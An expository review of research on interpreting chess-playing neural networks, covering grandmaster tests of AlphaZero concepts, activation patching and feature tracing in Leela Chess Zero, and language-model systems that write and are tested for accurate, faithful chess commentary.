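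Even a real improvement would not prove that the players learned the concepts. They may have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong. Suppose each puzzle has four plausible moves, and a player always picks the most natural one, which is never correct. After seeing a dozen solutions, the player stops choosing it and guesses among the other three. The player's score would rise from zero to about a third without any new understanding of chess. This concern is more serious because the method selected positions where AlphaZero's move was hard for a weaker network to find and the idea was uncommon in human games.

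Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and say its effect is unclear. They argue that top players should be less susceptible than weaker ones because they already look for unusual ideas when they analyse. This is reasonable, and marking correct moves with wrong reasons as errors should also have excluded some lucky guesses. But the first player's score rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, and a change in what that player expected of the puzzles could explain a good part of the increase.

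The test on grandmasters lacked a comparison that the student networks had. One group of grandmasters could have studied puzzles for a concept while another studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions. If both groups then improved equally on new puzzles for that concept, the concept would have added nothing. With only four players, the researchers could still have taught each player one concept and tested them on both that concept and another. Players who had only learned to expect odd moves would have improved on both.

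The scoring also treats AlphaZero's choice as the correct answer, although AlphaZero can be wrong. In some positions several moves may be equally good, and a player who finds one that AlphaZero didn't choose gets no credit. The scores therefore measure how well grandmasters can predict AlphaZero's moves for the right reasons, not whether they became stronger. Measuring improvement would require having them play games or checking all their answers with another engine.

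The players' comments suggest that they often understood a solution once they had seen it. One called an idea "clever", and another described a solution as very nice but hard to spot. This fits what grandmasters had said about AlphaZero's published games, that its moves were usually harder to find than to understand afterwards.

Schut and colleagues describe the human test as a preliminary proof of concept, which seems right. They think a larger study is needed to draw statistical conclusions, and that other players might need other teaching methods. They would also like to let players try their own moves against AlphaZero during the learning phase. A grandmaster who preferred 9.Be3 could then play it and find out why AlphaZero didn't, instead of guessing the reason from AlphaZero's line.

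Schut and colleagues could not share AlphaZero's code or the games they used, because both are proprietary, and they withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. Other researchers therefore cannot check the marking or rerun the method on the same network. But the team published the puzzles, which anyone could use to test a new group of players against a control group.

### Whether new concepts need new words

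The researchers gave the grandmasters no names for the concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words to understand what machines have learned. Been Kim also worked on the grandmaster study. Chess players use words like "fork" and "pin" because these words are specific enough to be informative but apply in many positions. Hewitt and colleagues think that a full record of a network's calculation is too detailed to be useful in this way, while a statement that AlphaZero will give up material for a positional advantage is too general. Many of the themes that Sadler and Regan found in AlphaZero's games are about that general.

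Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe any new idea if the description is long enough, but they argue that a long description is awkward to use and hard to combine with other ideas. This matters in a game, where a player with a few minutes to think can look for a fork but cannot work through a page of conditions. Still, a name is useful only once people can recognise what it refers to, and nobody has yet clearly stated what the concept with 9.Bg5 is.

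Hewitt and colleagues also write that the grandmasters learned the concepts, and that this showed the ideas were "alien, but learnable". This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because the grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts, and the test could not separate learning the concepts from learning what kind of move to expect.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes AI systems that teach by working out what the user already knows and adapting their explanations to it. The grandmasters instead all received AlphaZero's lines in the same form, whether they had missed the first move or found it for the wrong reason.

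### Whether the concepts carry over

Some evidence from another network suggests that human concepts fit the later layers least well. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. This supports the decision to look for new concepts near the end of AlphaZero's network. It doesn't show that the deeper layers contain better ideas, because the network might only be storing familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

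Lomasov and colleagues also point out that the AlphaZero study used only standard chess positions. The network they examined reaches a rating of about 2750 in standard chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960 (Fischer random chess). Some of what a network learns may therefore depend on familiar set-ups. Testing AlphaZero's concepts on Chess960 positions would show whether they apply to chess generally or depend on particular arrangements of pieces.

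A player also needs to know when a concept does not apply. All the puzzles given to the grandmasters were prototypes, so the concept was relevant every time, whereas in a game nobody tells the player whether a concept applies.

Press and Golubev test for this problem in explanations written by language models. They check whether the reason given for a move is true in new positions where the advantage remains, and false in very similar positions where a weaker move has lost it. One proposed reason was that Black had a pawn on d6. This was true in the good positions shown to the model and false in the bad ones, but it was also true in the similar positions where the advantage had been lost.

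The same kind of test would suit grandmasters, and the queen sacrifice after 9.Bg5 provides two positions for it. A player who has learned the idea should sacrifice the queen when Black's pawn is on h6 but not when it is on h7. If the player has learned only that AlphaZero often plays surprising moves, they would sacrifice the queen in both positions and lose the game with the pawn on h7.

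## Tracing how Leela Chess Zero reaches a move

DeepMind keeps AlphaZero's code private, so researchers who want to trace how a strong chess network chooses a move have turned to Leela Chess Zero. Anyone can download Leela's networks, run them on a home computer and change their activations during a run. Lichess publishes millions of puzzles with known solutions, so researchers can tell whether the network found the right move.

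Leela's newer networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models. Leela has a set of activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has one for each word or part of a word. Every layer contains attention heads, small units that carry information from one square to another. A researcher can therefore study what the activations on h4 contribute to a move, or what a particular head carries from h4 to g6.

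Most of this work examines the policy network without the search. With a single pass per position, the network plays at a Lichess rating of over 2600. In the full engine it supplies only the probability P in the formula that guides MCTS, so tracing it can explain why the search explores a move early, but not why the engine plays it.

### Swapping activations between two positions

A network might choose a good move because it resembles good moves in similar positions, or because the network computes what happens next. To find out which, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, needed positions where resemblance would not be enough to find the right move. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning move, removed those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, and kept only those that the main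 network solved. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5 per cent) remained.

In one of these puzzles White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives mate. The researchers tested what causes the network to choose the knight move with a technique called activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the knight move.
2. Run it on an altered position that differs in one small detail, such as a piece on h6, so that the knight move is no longer best.
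3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but in one layer replace the activations of one square with those from the altered position.
4. Measure how far the probability of the knight move falls.

A large fall means the replaced activations carried information the network needed. To find useful alterations, the researchers generated many small random changes and kept those that greatly affected the main network but had little effect on the weaker one.

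Jenner and colleagues measured the fall in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Unsurprisingly, the altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in the late layers. In the middle layers, the most important square was often the one where the player's *next* move would land (h4 in the example). Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest fall among the 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

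The network's choice of a first move depends on information stored at the square where a piece will land on the third half-move. Jenner and colleagues call this learned look-ahead, because nobody programmed it and the network ran without search.

### What the attention heads carry

Information on h4 can affect a move to g6 only if the network carries it from one square to the other. The network has 15 layers of 24 heads, and each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights (4,096 entries) that set how much information each square takes from every other. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest entry in its table was the weight for carrying information from the third half-move's square to the first move's square.

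They then set only this entry to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had much less effect. The single entry's effect is striking for one number out of about 1.5 million, but it was smaller in most puzzles, so the network must often use other routes.

The researchers found other heads that link squares a single piece move apart: 22 for knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. If the third half-move is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could carry information about what a rook on h4 would attack. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked the information these heads carry from the third half-move's square, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect.

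Finally, they trained a probe to recover the third half-move from the activations. The probe is given the square where the first move lands, and it predicts the square where the third half-move lands and then the square that piece comes from. Its accuracy peaked at 92 per cent after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

These figures are better than they would be in ordinary positions, because every puzzle had one clear best line and the network had already solved every puzzle. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 per cent before the selection. The results were weaker in the other 17 per cent. Jenner and colleagues could not explain why the square of the opponent's reply matters so little, although a player calculating the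 same line would have to consider the reply.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines how the same network represents moves further ahead. Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh half-moves, which were weaker for more distant moves. A probe for the seventh half-move had low accuracy, though it did better than on an untrained network. Probes could also identify the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had little direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves.

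The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Head 12 in layer 12 was most important when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. It mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while head 17 in the same layer mattered more in other lines. The same pattern of captures triggered head 12 whether the pattern came at the start of a line or two half-moves later, which suggests a reusable mechanism.

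Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves a probability of about half each. Patching the square of the third half-move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. He concludes that the network considers several lines, which seems right, but the result doesn't show that the network compares them. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so making one line's first move less likely raises the probability of the other's. Head 12 carried information within each line, with no sign that it carried any between them.

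Cruz says he cannot tell whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. A network could have learned that a rook move to h4 is dangerous whenever the h-pawn can be lured away, and it could store that information on the h4 square without working through any moves. He suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, where calculation should still work but memorised patterns might fail.

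### Reading a move from every layer

Patching shows which activations matter, but not which move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek find that move for every layer with a version of a technique called the logit lens. To read layer 6, for example, they switch off what all later layers would add and pass the rest to the part of the network that outputs move probabilities.

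When readouts from different layers played one another, the readout from the input alone had a rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 after layer 5 but only to 1082 after layer 10. Most of the gain came in the last four layers, and the complete network reached 2268. But a weak readout doesn't prove that a layer contains little chess knowledge, because training fitted the output only to what the last layer produces.

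The readouts do not settle gradually on one move. In one puzzle, Black wins with 1...Ng3+ 2.hxg3 Rh6, which is checkmate. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Readout after | Preferred move | Its probability | Probability of Ng3+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Qf2 | 24% | 7% |
| Layer 4 | Qxb2 | 28% | 0.4% |
| Layer 6 | Ng3+ | 27% | 27% |
| Layer 9 | Qg1+ | 49% | 19% |
| Layer 11 | Ng3+ | 39% | 39% |
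| Layer 12 | Rh6 | 52% | 28% |
| Layer 13 | Ng3+ | 49% | 49% |
| Layer 14 (final) | Ng3+ | 88% | 88% |

In the early layers, captures rank highest. After layers 9 and 10, the top move is a queen check that loses the queen. After layer 12 it is Rh6, the mating move played one turn too early. Players may recognise this order from their own thinking, with captures and checks before quieter or less obvious moves, but the resemblance could be superficial. The network goes through these stages in a fixed number of steps and cannot return to an earlier one.

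### Solutions found and then dropped

Sandmann and colleagues use the term "forgotten puzzles" for those in which a middle layer ranks the correct move first but the final layer doesn't. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the complete network solved 88.6 per cent. Their other results imply that about 450 of the 1,140 failures (roughly 40 per cent) were forgotten puzzles. They also applied the selection rules of Jenner and colleagues to a larger collection and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

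Some of these could be accidents. In the puzzle above, eight of the 38 legal moves rank first at some layer, so eight moves picked at random would include the correct one about a fifth of the time. But Sandmann and colleagues found that in 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last set of attention heads, and only the final processing step displaces it. When they repeated the earlier tests on forgotten puzzles, the square of the third half-move was again unusually important, and probes recovered that move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

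The researchers also cut the single entry in head 12 of layer 12. They tested this on forgotten puzzles in which they had found look-ahead by patching and the second-last layer still preferred the right move. After the cut, the right move no longer ranked first in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles. Look-ahead therefore clearly contributes to many of these solutions, but in the other 70 per cent the right move still ranked first without this route.

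In the larger collection, 87.3 per cent of the solutions to forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and 76.9 per cent start with a check. In 68.3 per cent of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. Yet in 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move its policy chose.

### A preference for safe moves

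Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers have a learned preference for safety, which works in most positions but overrides the result of look-ahead in these. To measure it, they used terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and calculated how much the moves a layer favours would change each term:

preference = Σ p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before)]

Here p(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and c is the Stockfish term, such as king safety. Suppose a layer gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3, and that A raises king safety by 20 points while B lowers it by 40. The layer's preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king, while late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

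The researchers then calculated the direction in the activations that raises or lowers the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations after layer 13 against that preference. The solve rate on the general set rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, and the network recovered the solutions to 71.7 per cent of the puzzles in the forgotten collection. Random pushes had much less effect.

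This is good evidence that the preference for safe moves contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that removing the preference uncovers a solution that was already there, because the same push also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward sacrifices and checks, so any change that makes the network more aggressive should help. The push also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had solved before. These results don't show whether the altered network would play better in ordinary games, and a preference that training produced over millions of games is probably useful in most of them.

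Search often recovers the forgotten move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and the correct move received the most visits in 99.4 per cent of them. Had these positions come up in training, the network would have learned to prefer that move. In the playing engine, a low P means that the search takes longer to try the move, but once it does, the move's high average value makes the search return to it. A forgotten puzzle is therefore mainly a problem when Leela has very little time.

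### Splitting the computation into readable parts

A single head or layer accounts for only a small part of how the network reaches a move. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues tried to follow the whole process in BT4, a stronger Leela network. Without search, BT4 solves 99.6 per cent of mates in one and 70.7 per cent of mates in five.

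The main obstacle is that a single activation rarely stands for one idea. The network packs many more ideas into its activations than there are numbers, so each number takes part in several. Lin and colleagues therefore trained sparse replacement layers, substitutes that imitate parts of the network but do their work with a few separate features. For the part of a layer that processes each square by itself, the substitute calculates:

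z = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

output = W₂z + b₂

Here x stands for the input activations, the W's and b's are numbers fitted in training, and z is the list of features. TopK keeps the K largest features and sets the rest to zero. If K is 2, features of 0.2, 3.1, 0.5 and 1.4 become 0, 3.1, 0 and 1.4. In BT4, each substitute has 16,384 features and keeps 30 per square. A similar substitute for the attention heads also records which squares each feature took its information from.

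Because so few features are active, a person can look up the positions where a feature is strongest and try to name it. Three chess players rated the features' consistency from 1 to 5. The features for processing single squares scored 4.15 and the attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's ordinary units.

The researchers also tested some of their labels with rules. A feature labelled as an enemy knight was active only on enemy knights. When a feature labelled as a mating threat by the enemy queen was active, that threat was present 67 per cent of the time, but the feature was active in only 10 per cent of the cases where the threat was present. The labels are therefore reliable for simple features but only approximate for tactical ideas.

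### One position from start to finish

To trace a move, Lin and colleagues remove each active feature in turn and measure how much the move's probability changes. In their main example, they keep the 200 most influential features and map the links between them by removing each one and seeing which later features change.

In that example White can mate immediately with Qxh7. The queen is on h3, and a bishop on d3 protects it on h7. Black has a rook on f7 and a knight on g7. BT4 splits most of its probability among three moves, giving the pawn capture fxg7+ 35.8 per cent, the mate 28.8 per cent and Qxd7 26.1 per cent.

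In the first layer, one feature marks White's pawn on g2. Another marks the squares Black's rook covers along its rank and is active on g7 but not on h7. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the information that the bishop on d3 controls h7. Later features combine this into an attack with the queen, and a feature in layer 13 marks h7 as a mating square. The network then calculates the score of Qxh7 from the activations on h3 and h7.

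Lin and colleagues tested several of these steps by changing the features or the board.

| Change | Probability of Qxh7 mate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the links from d3 to h7 in the three bishop features | 23.4% |
| Reverse the three bishop features | 0.7% |
| Mark h7 as covered by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for the pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the pawn itself from the board | 91.7% |

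Any player would understand the changes involving the bishop and rook, since Qxh7 is mate only if the bishop protects the queen and no black piece can take it. But cutting the bishop's links lowered the probability by just over five percentage points. Either other features carry the same information, or the network relies on it less than a player would. Reversing the features had a much larger effect, but it may put the network in a state that no real position would produce.

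The pawn on g2 is harder to explain, because it has nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues argue that the network overvalues the pawn's defensive role and therefore neglects the immediate win. They traced part of the effect to a feature for a queen exchange on h3, where the pawn protects White's queen. Removing the pawn feature raised the probability of the mate by 62 percentage points, but directly weakening the queen-exchange feature raised it by only 3.6.

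Much of the rise in Qxh7's probability may simply reflect lower scores for other moves. The network gives every move a score and converts the scores into probabilities, so a move's probability rises when the scores of other moves fall. The scores of fxg7+ and Qxd7 both collapsed when the researchers removed the pawn feature. Without the pawn, White's queen on h3 is unprotected, and fxg7+ leaves it there. If the score of Qxh7 had stayed exactly the same, its probability would still have risen to about 68 per cent. The trace therefore explains fairly well why the network stopped preferring the other moves, but much less well why it had underrated Qxh7, which is mate in one.

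### What "parallel reasoning" means

Lin and colleagues also compared the traces of the network's two favourite moves in many positions. They used three measures:

- Path overlap is the number of features the two moves share, divided by the number that appear in either trace. Each trace contains the 100 most influential features. If the traces share 13 of them, the overlap is 13/187, or 7 per cent.
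- Path cohesion is the average change in a later feature of a trace when the researchers remove an earlier feature of the same trace.
- Path coupling is the same average for features from two different traces.

The average overlap was 7.05 per cent. It fell to 1.63 per cent when the network strongly preferred one move and rose to 8.39 per cent when the top two moves were close. In positions with a clear favourite, cohesion was 67.1 per cent and coupling only 1.8 per cent, so features had strong effects within their own trace and almost none on the other move's trace.

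Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The network works on several candidate moves at once, largely with separate features, and the moves affect each other mainly at the end, when it converts their scores into probabilities. The separate lines that Cruz found are consistent with this. A grandmaster reasons quite differently when he rejects one move because of a problem and then looks for another that avoids it.

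Part of the separation follows from the network's design. The output calculates each move's score from only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it goes to, so the information for different moves has to end up in different places. By the last layer, nearly all the influential features in the traces were on those two squares. The traces also overlapped most, at 13.7 per cent, when both moves started from the same square. Even then they mostly differed, so the design may not explain all of the separation.

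### How the computation changes with skill

A trace also depends on how strong a player the network is meant to be. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players instead of looking for the best move. It takes a rating as an input, so the same network can imitate a beginner or a strong player. The network mixes two sets of numbers, using 86 per cent of the "weak" set and 14 per cent of the "strong" set for a rating of 700, and equal parts of each for 2500.

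In this September 2026 study, Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings between 700 and 2500, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. He then calculated the average layer of the heads, weighted by their effects:

average layer = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

Suppose one head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 and one in layer 6 has an effect of 0.2. The average layer, weighted by effect, is (1.2 + 1.2)/0.8 = 3. If the layer 6 head's effect rises to 0.6, the average becomes 4.

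Something similar happened in Maia-3. For forks, where one piece attacks the king and queen at once, the average layer moved deeper at each of the 18 steps in rating. The total shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks and between 0.52 and 0.55 for forks by other pieces. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same at every rating, while two deeper heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks. These two heads seem to follow the way a knight moves, and they accounted for 30 per cent of the total effect at 2500.

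Litman compares this with evidence that stronger human players plan further ahead. But the deeper layers don't appear to be doing longer calculations, because solutions to mates in three shifted no further than solutions to mates in one. Blunders and quiet moves also shifted, though less. A more cautious conclusion is that a head that matters at one skill level may matter much less at another, even for the same move and network. Maia-3 imitates people, so the result may not apply to Leela.

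### How much remains unexplained

These studies have traced parts of the policy in selected positions. They show that information about later moves influences the first move, that specific attention heads carry some of this information, and that late layers can override the result. They don't cover most of what the engine does when it plays, including how the network computes its value output and how the search combines thousands of these values.

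Even the policy is only partly understood. Jenner and colleagues identified the heads that follow knight, bishop and rook moves but did not study how the network determines what each head attends to. These heads are only 78 of the 360 and probably have other uses. Sandmann and colleagues can weaken the preference for safe moves but cannot say exactly how the network implements it.

Lin and colleagues' replacement layers cover the whole network but copy it imperfectly. They reproduce more than 60 per cent of the variation in the output of each part they replace, so a trace can miss up to 40 per cent of the variation in some parts. They are least accurate for attention in the middle layers. Each trace keeps only the most influential features, and some of these have no name.

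### Whether a grandmaster could use the trace

None of these studies tested whether a trace helps a player. A trace plainly wouldn't help with Qxh7, because a beginner can confirm in a few seconds that the move is mate, while the explanation of BT4's hesitation involves hundreds of features and remains doubtful.

A more promising case from Lin and colleagues is the knight sacrifice Ne5, the only move that keeps White's advantage in a complicated middlegame. BT4 gives it a probability of 42.7 per cent, and even a strong club player might prefer the natural developing move Bg2. The trace contains features for opening the d-file for White's rook, preparing a queen check on f7 and supporting a later Bg2. A player could look for these reasons in other positions. But a grandmaster could probably find them by studying the move on a board, and they would still need to see the line, because the trace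 doesn't show which reason is decisive or prove that the sacrifice works.

The readout from the second-last layer is about 600 rating points weaker than the complete network, so when the two disagree, the final layer is usually right. If the second-last layer ranks a sacrifice first and the final layer ranks a quiet move first, a player could use the disagreement as a warning to look at the sacrifice, but would need to know in which kinds of position the earlier layer deserves more trust.

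The forgotten puzzles give a partial answer, which is the most practical result for someone who works with Leela. When Leela's policy wrongly prefers a quiet move, the move it rejected is likely to be a check or a sacrifice. A grandmaster who sees only a very short analysis can therefore examine the forcing moves before accepting the engine's choice. This pattern helps him judge when the network is unreliable, which he can't do from the engine's evaluation alone. The advice loses most of its value with a longer search, because Leela will usually have found the sacrifice by then.

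## Putting engine moves into words

Most players want a move explained in a sentence or two, and neither an evaluation nor a trace with hundreds of features does that. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes an interview in which Anand says that people can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why". Language models write fluent explanations but usually play far worse than engines, so researchers have tried to combine the two.

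A comment on an engine's move can be true of the position, helpful to the player, or faithful, meaning that it describes what made the engine choose the move. A comment can have any one of these qualities without the others, so each needs its own test.

### From activations to a comment

*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) describes Concept-guided Chess Commentary (CCC), a system that connects a Leela network to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, through 21 concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation. Three of the concepts (material, imbalance and pawns) apply to the whole position. The other 18 are nine features, such as mobility and king safety, each counted separately for White and Black.

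For each concept, Stockfish 8 scored 200,000 positions from Lichess. The researchers ran the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring positions through Leela and recorded the activations of the last layer before the policy and value outputs. They then found the boundary that best separates the two groups in these activations. The concept vector is perpendicular to this boundary, and a position's distance from the boundary is its score for the concept. On average, the boundary put 91 per cent of test positions on the correct side. But the researchers labelled only extreme cases, so this figure doesn't show how well the scores work in ordinary positions.

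To pick the concepts that matter for a move, CCC compares the scores before and after it:

change = score after the move − score before the move

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a move changes Black's king safety from 0.3 to −1.1, White's threats from 0.2 to 0.9 and White's space from 0.5 to 0.6. King safety ranks first because it changes the most, by −1.4, compared with +0.7 for threats and +0.1 for space. CCC could do the same calculation for a move the engine rejects, so the ranking shows what a move changes, which may differ from what the engine's choice depended on.

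GPT-4o then receives the position in text form, the move, the engine's evaluation and the top concepts. It also gets some sample comments and a list of every attack on an opposing piece, which discourages it from inventing pieces. In one example, Black moves the queen to d3. GPT-4o on its own wrote incorrectly that this avoided exchanges. When CCC supplied concepts that included Black's passed pawns, GPT-4o wrote that the queen supports the advance of the pawn on c3.

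### How players rated the comments

Kim and colleagues recruited five players with an average Chess.com rating of 1776. Each player rated five comments on each of 50 moves, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on a chess forum | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| An older program trained on forum comments | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
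| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o with the engine's evaluation | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| CCC | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The older program ranked first for correctness largely because its comments said very little. They averaged nine words, and one said only that Black moves his queen to a safe square. CCC's comments were three times as long as the older program's and about as accurate as those people wrote.

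The engine and the concepts mostly prevented simple errors. References to illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 46 to 20 per cent, and tactical misunderstandings from 46 to 26 per cent. Misunderstandings of long-term advantages stayed at 28 per cent. CCC therefore did not improve explanations of the quiet moves that players most need help understanding. The true rate could be higher, because club players may not notice when an explanation of such a move is wrong.

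### Checking comments against the board

Kim and colleagues also had a language model grade comments automatically, with an engine's evaluation as a hint. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues tested this method on 500 comments in *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026). In 264 of the comments, at least half of the checkable claims were false, but the automatic judge gave about 40 per cent of those comments at least four out of five for relevance.

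The ACT-Eval method splits a comment into small claims and checks each one with chess software. According to one comment, a queen move to e4 centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. The queen does stand in the centre, but it doesn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

Hebbar and colleagues used ACT-Eval on several leading language models, with and without access to Stockfish and other chess tools. They also measured how many of the ideas in expert commentary each model mentioned.

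| Model | False claims without tools | False claims with tools | Expert ideas covered with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 57.2% |

If errors were independent, a comment with ten claims would contain at least one false claim more than half the time, even at the lowest error rate of 7.5 per cent. The real rates may be higher, because four players who reviewed 50 of ACT-Eval's automatic verdicts usually agreed with the "false" verdicts but much less often with the "true" ones.

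Tools made the biggest difference to whether the models recognised bad moves. Of 265 moves, 41 were clear mistakes or blunders. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but only about one in eight of them was bad. With tools, it criticised 43 moves, including all 41 bad ones. Praise or criticism from a language model that has not consulted an engine is therefore weak evidence of a move's quality.

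### Giving the language model the engine's activations

Two systems from autumn 2026 give the language model Leela's activations directly instead of a short list of concepts. For *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same language model. One received only a text summary of Leela's top moves and scores, while the other, LLAMIA, also received the activations. Twelve players rated 1700 or higher preferred LLAMIA's comments in 72.2 per cent of 180 comparisons. They saw a larger difference in insight than in accuracy, which suggests that the activations contain something useful that the summary leaves out.

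Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, went further with QUEEN, which chooses its own moves and explains them. They connected a small language model to the layers of a Leela network and trained it to answer questions about the board. It then went through seven rounds of training on its own improved explanations:

1. QUEEN explains a position and suggests three moves.
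2. It explains the position after each of those moves.
3. Another language model merges the three explanations into a new one for the original position.
4. The researchers use Stockfish to filter out explanations with worse moves and train QUEEN on the rest.

QUEEN's estimated Lichess rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730, although the estimate rests on only 32 games. In 1,000 ordinary positions, its first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1 per cent of the time, but its full line did so only 66.6 per cent of the time. A player could therefore trust the recommended move much more than the line meant to justify it.

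QUEEN's explanations were weaker than its moves. It scored 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess ideas, compared with 3.61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was also the judge, which may have inflated its score, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that this is a weakness of QUEEN. They suggest that when an explanation misnames an idea, the merging step can pass the error on to the next round.

### Whether a description helps someone play

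A player may like a comment and still play no better after reading it. Cui and colleagues measured the benefit by giving players a description of the engine's plan and having them play out the position. The description covers the engine's best moves against the three strongest replies at each turn. During the test, the opponent chooses whichever of several strong replies the player handles worst, so memorising one line is not enough. Stockfish evaluates the final position, and a formula converts its evaluation into a chance of winning:

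score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × cp))

Here cp is the evaluation in hundredths of a pawn. A level position scores 0.50, and an advantage of three pawns scores about 0.75. A description that takes a player from a level position to a three-pawn advantage therefore adds about 0.25.

Cui and colleagues mostly used language models as the players and added a smaller study with people. Describing the plan in words improved play, but the raw list of moves and replies usually helped the language models more, so the descriptions lost some detail. Naming a theme such as "fork" without giving any moves typically helped little.

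This test measures how much a comment helps players with the position it describes. It doesn't show whether they can use the idea in other positions. To test that, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had to solve new puzzles. A comment is more likely to help players in other positions if it describes what the chosen move achieves that another move does not. Press and Golubev asked eight language models for such comparisons and found that the models often gave surface observations instead.

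### A true and useful comment that is not faithful

An example from Kim and colleagues shows how a comment can be good without giving the engine's reason for a move. White has a queen on d5 and a bishop on f5, both attacked by a black pawn on e6. Black has a king on f7 and a queen behind it on g8. White plays 21.Bxe6+.

CCC's comment correctly says that the bishop wins a pawn with check and exposes Black's king, but it leaves out the main point. White's queen protects the bishop, so the king cannot take it and has to move, and the bishop then captures Black's queen on g8. A comment that explained this would help a player notice a king and queen on the same diagonal in other games.

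But Leela's network might have preferred the move mainly because it removes the pawn that attacks two white pieces. The comment about the queen would then still be true and useful, but not faithful. Researchers could test this by moving Black's queen off the diagonal and checking whether the network still preferred the capture, or by changing the relevant activations, as in the causal tests on Leela. If Stockfish had chosen the move, the comment would be closer to faithful, because its search would have found the capture of the queen.

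A language model that sees only the position and the move would write the same comment no matter which engine played it. It could even give a chess reason for Deep Blue's 44...Rd1, even though a bug in the program caused that move.

### Testing for faithfulness

*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tested language models that explained their own moves in 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova removed the move from each explanation and asked another model to identify it. If an explanation gives the reasons the first model chose its move, it should help the other model find that move.

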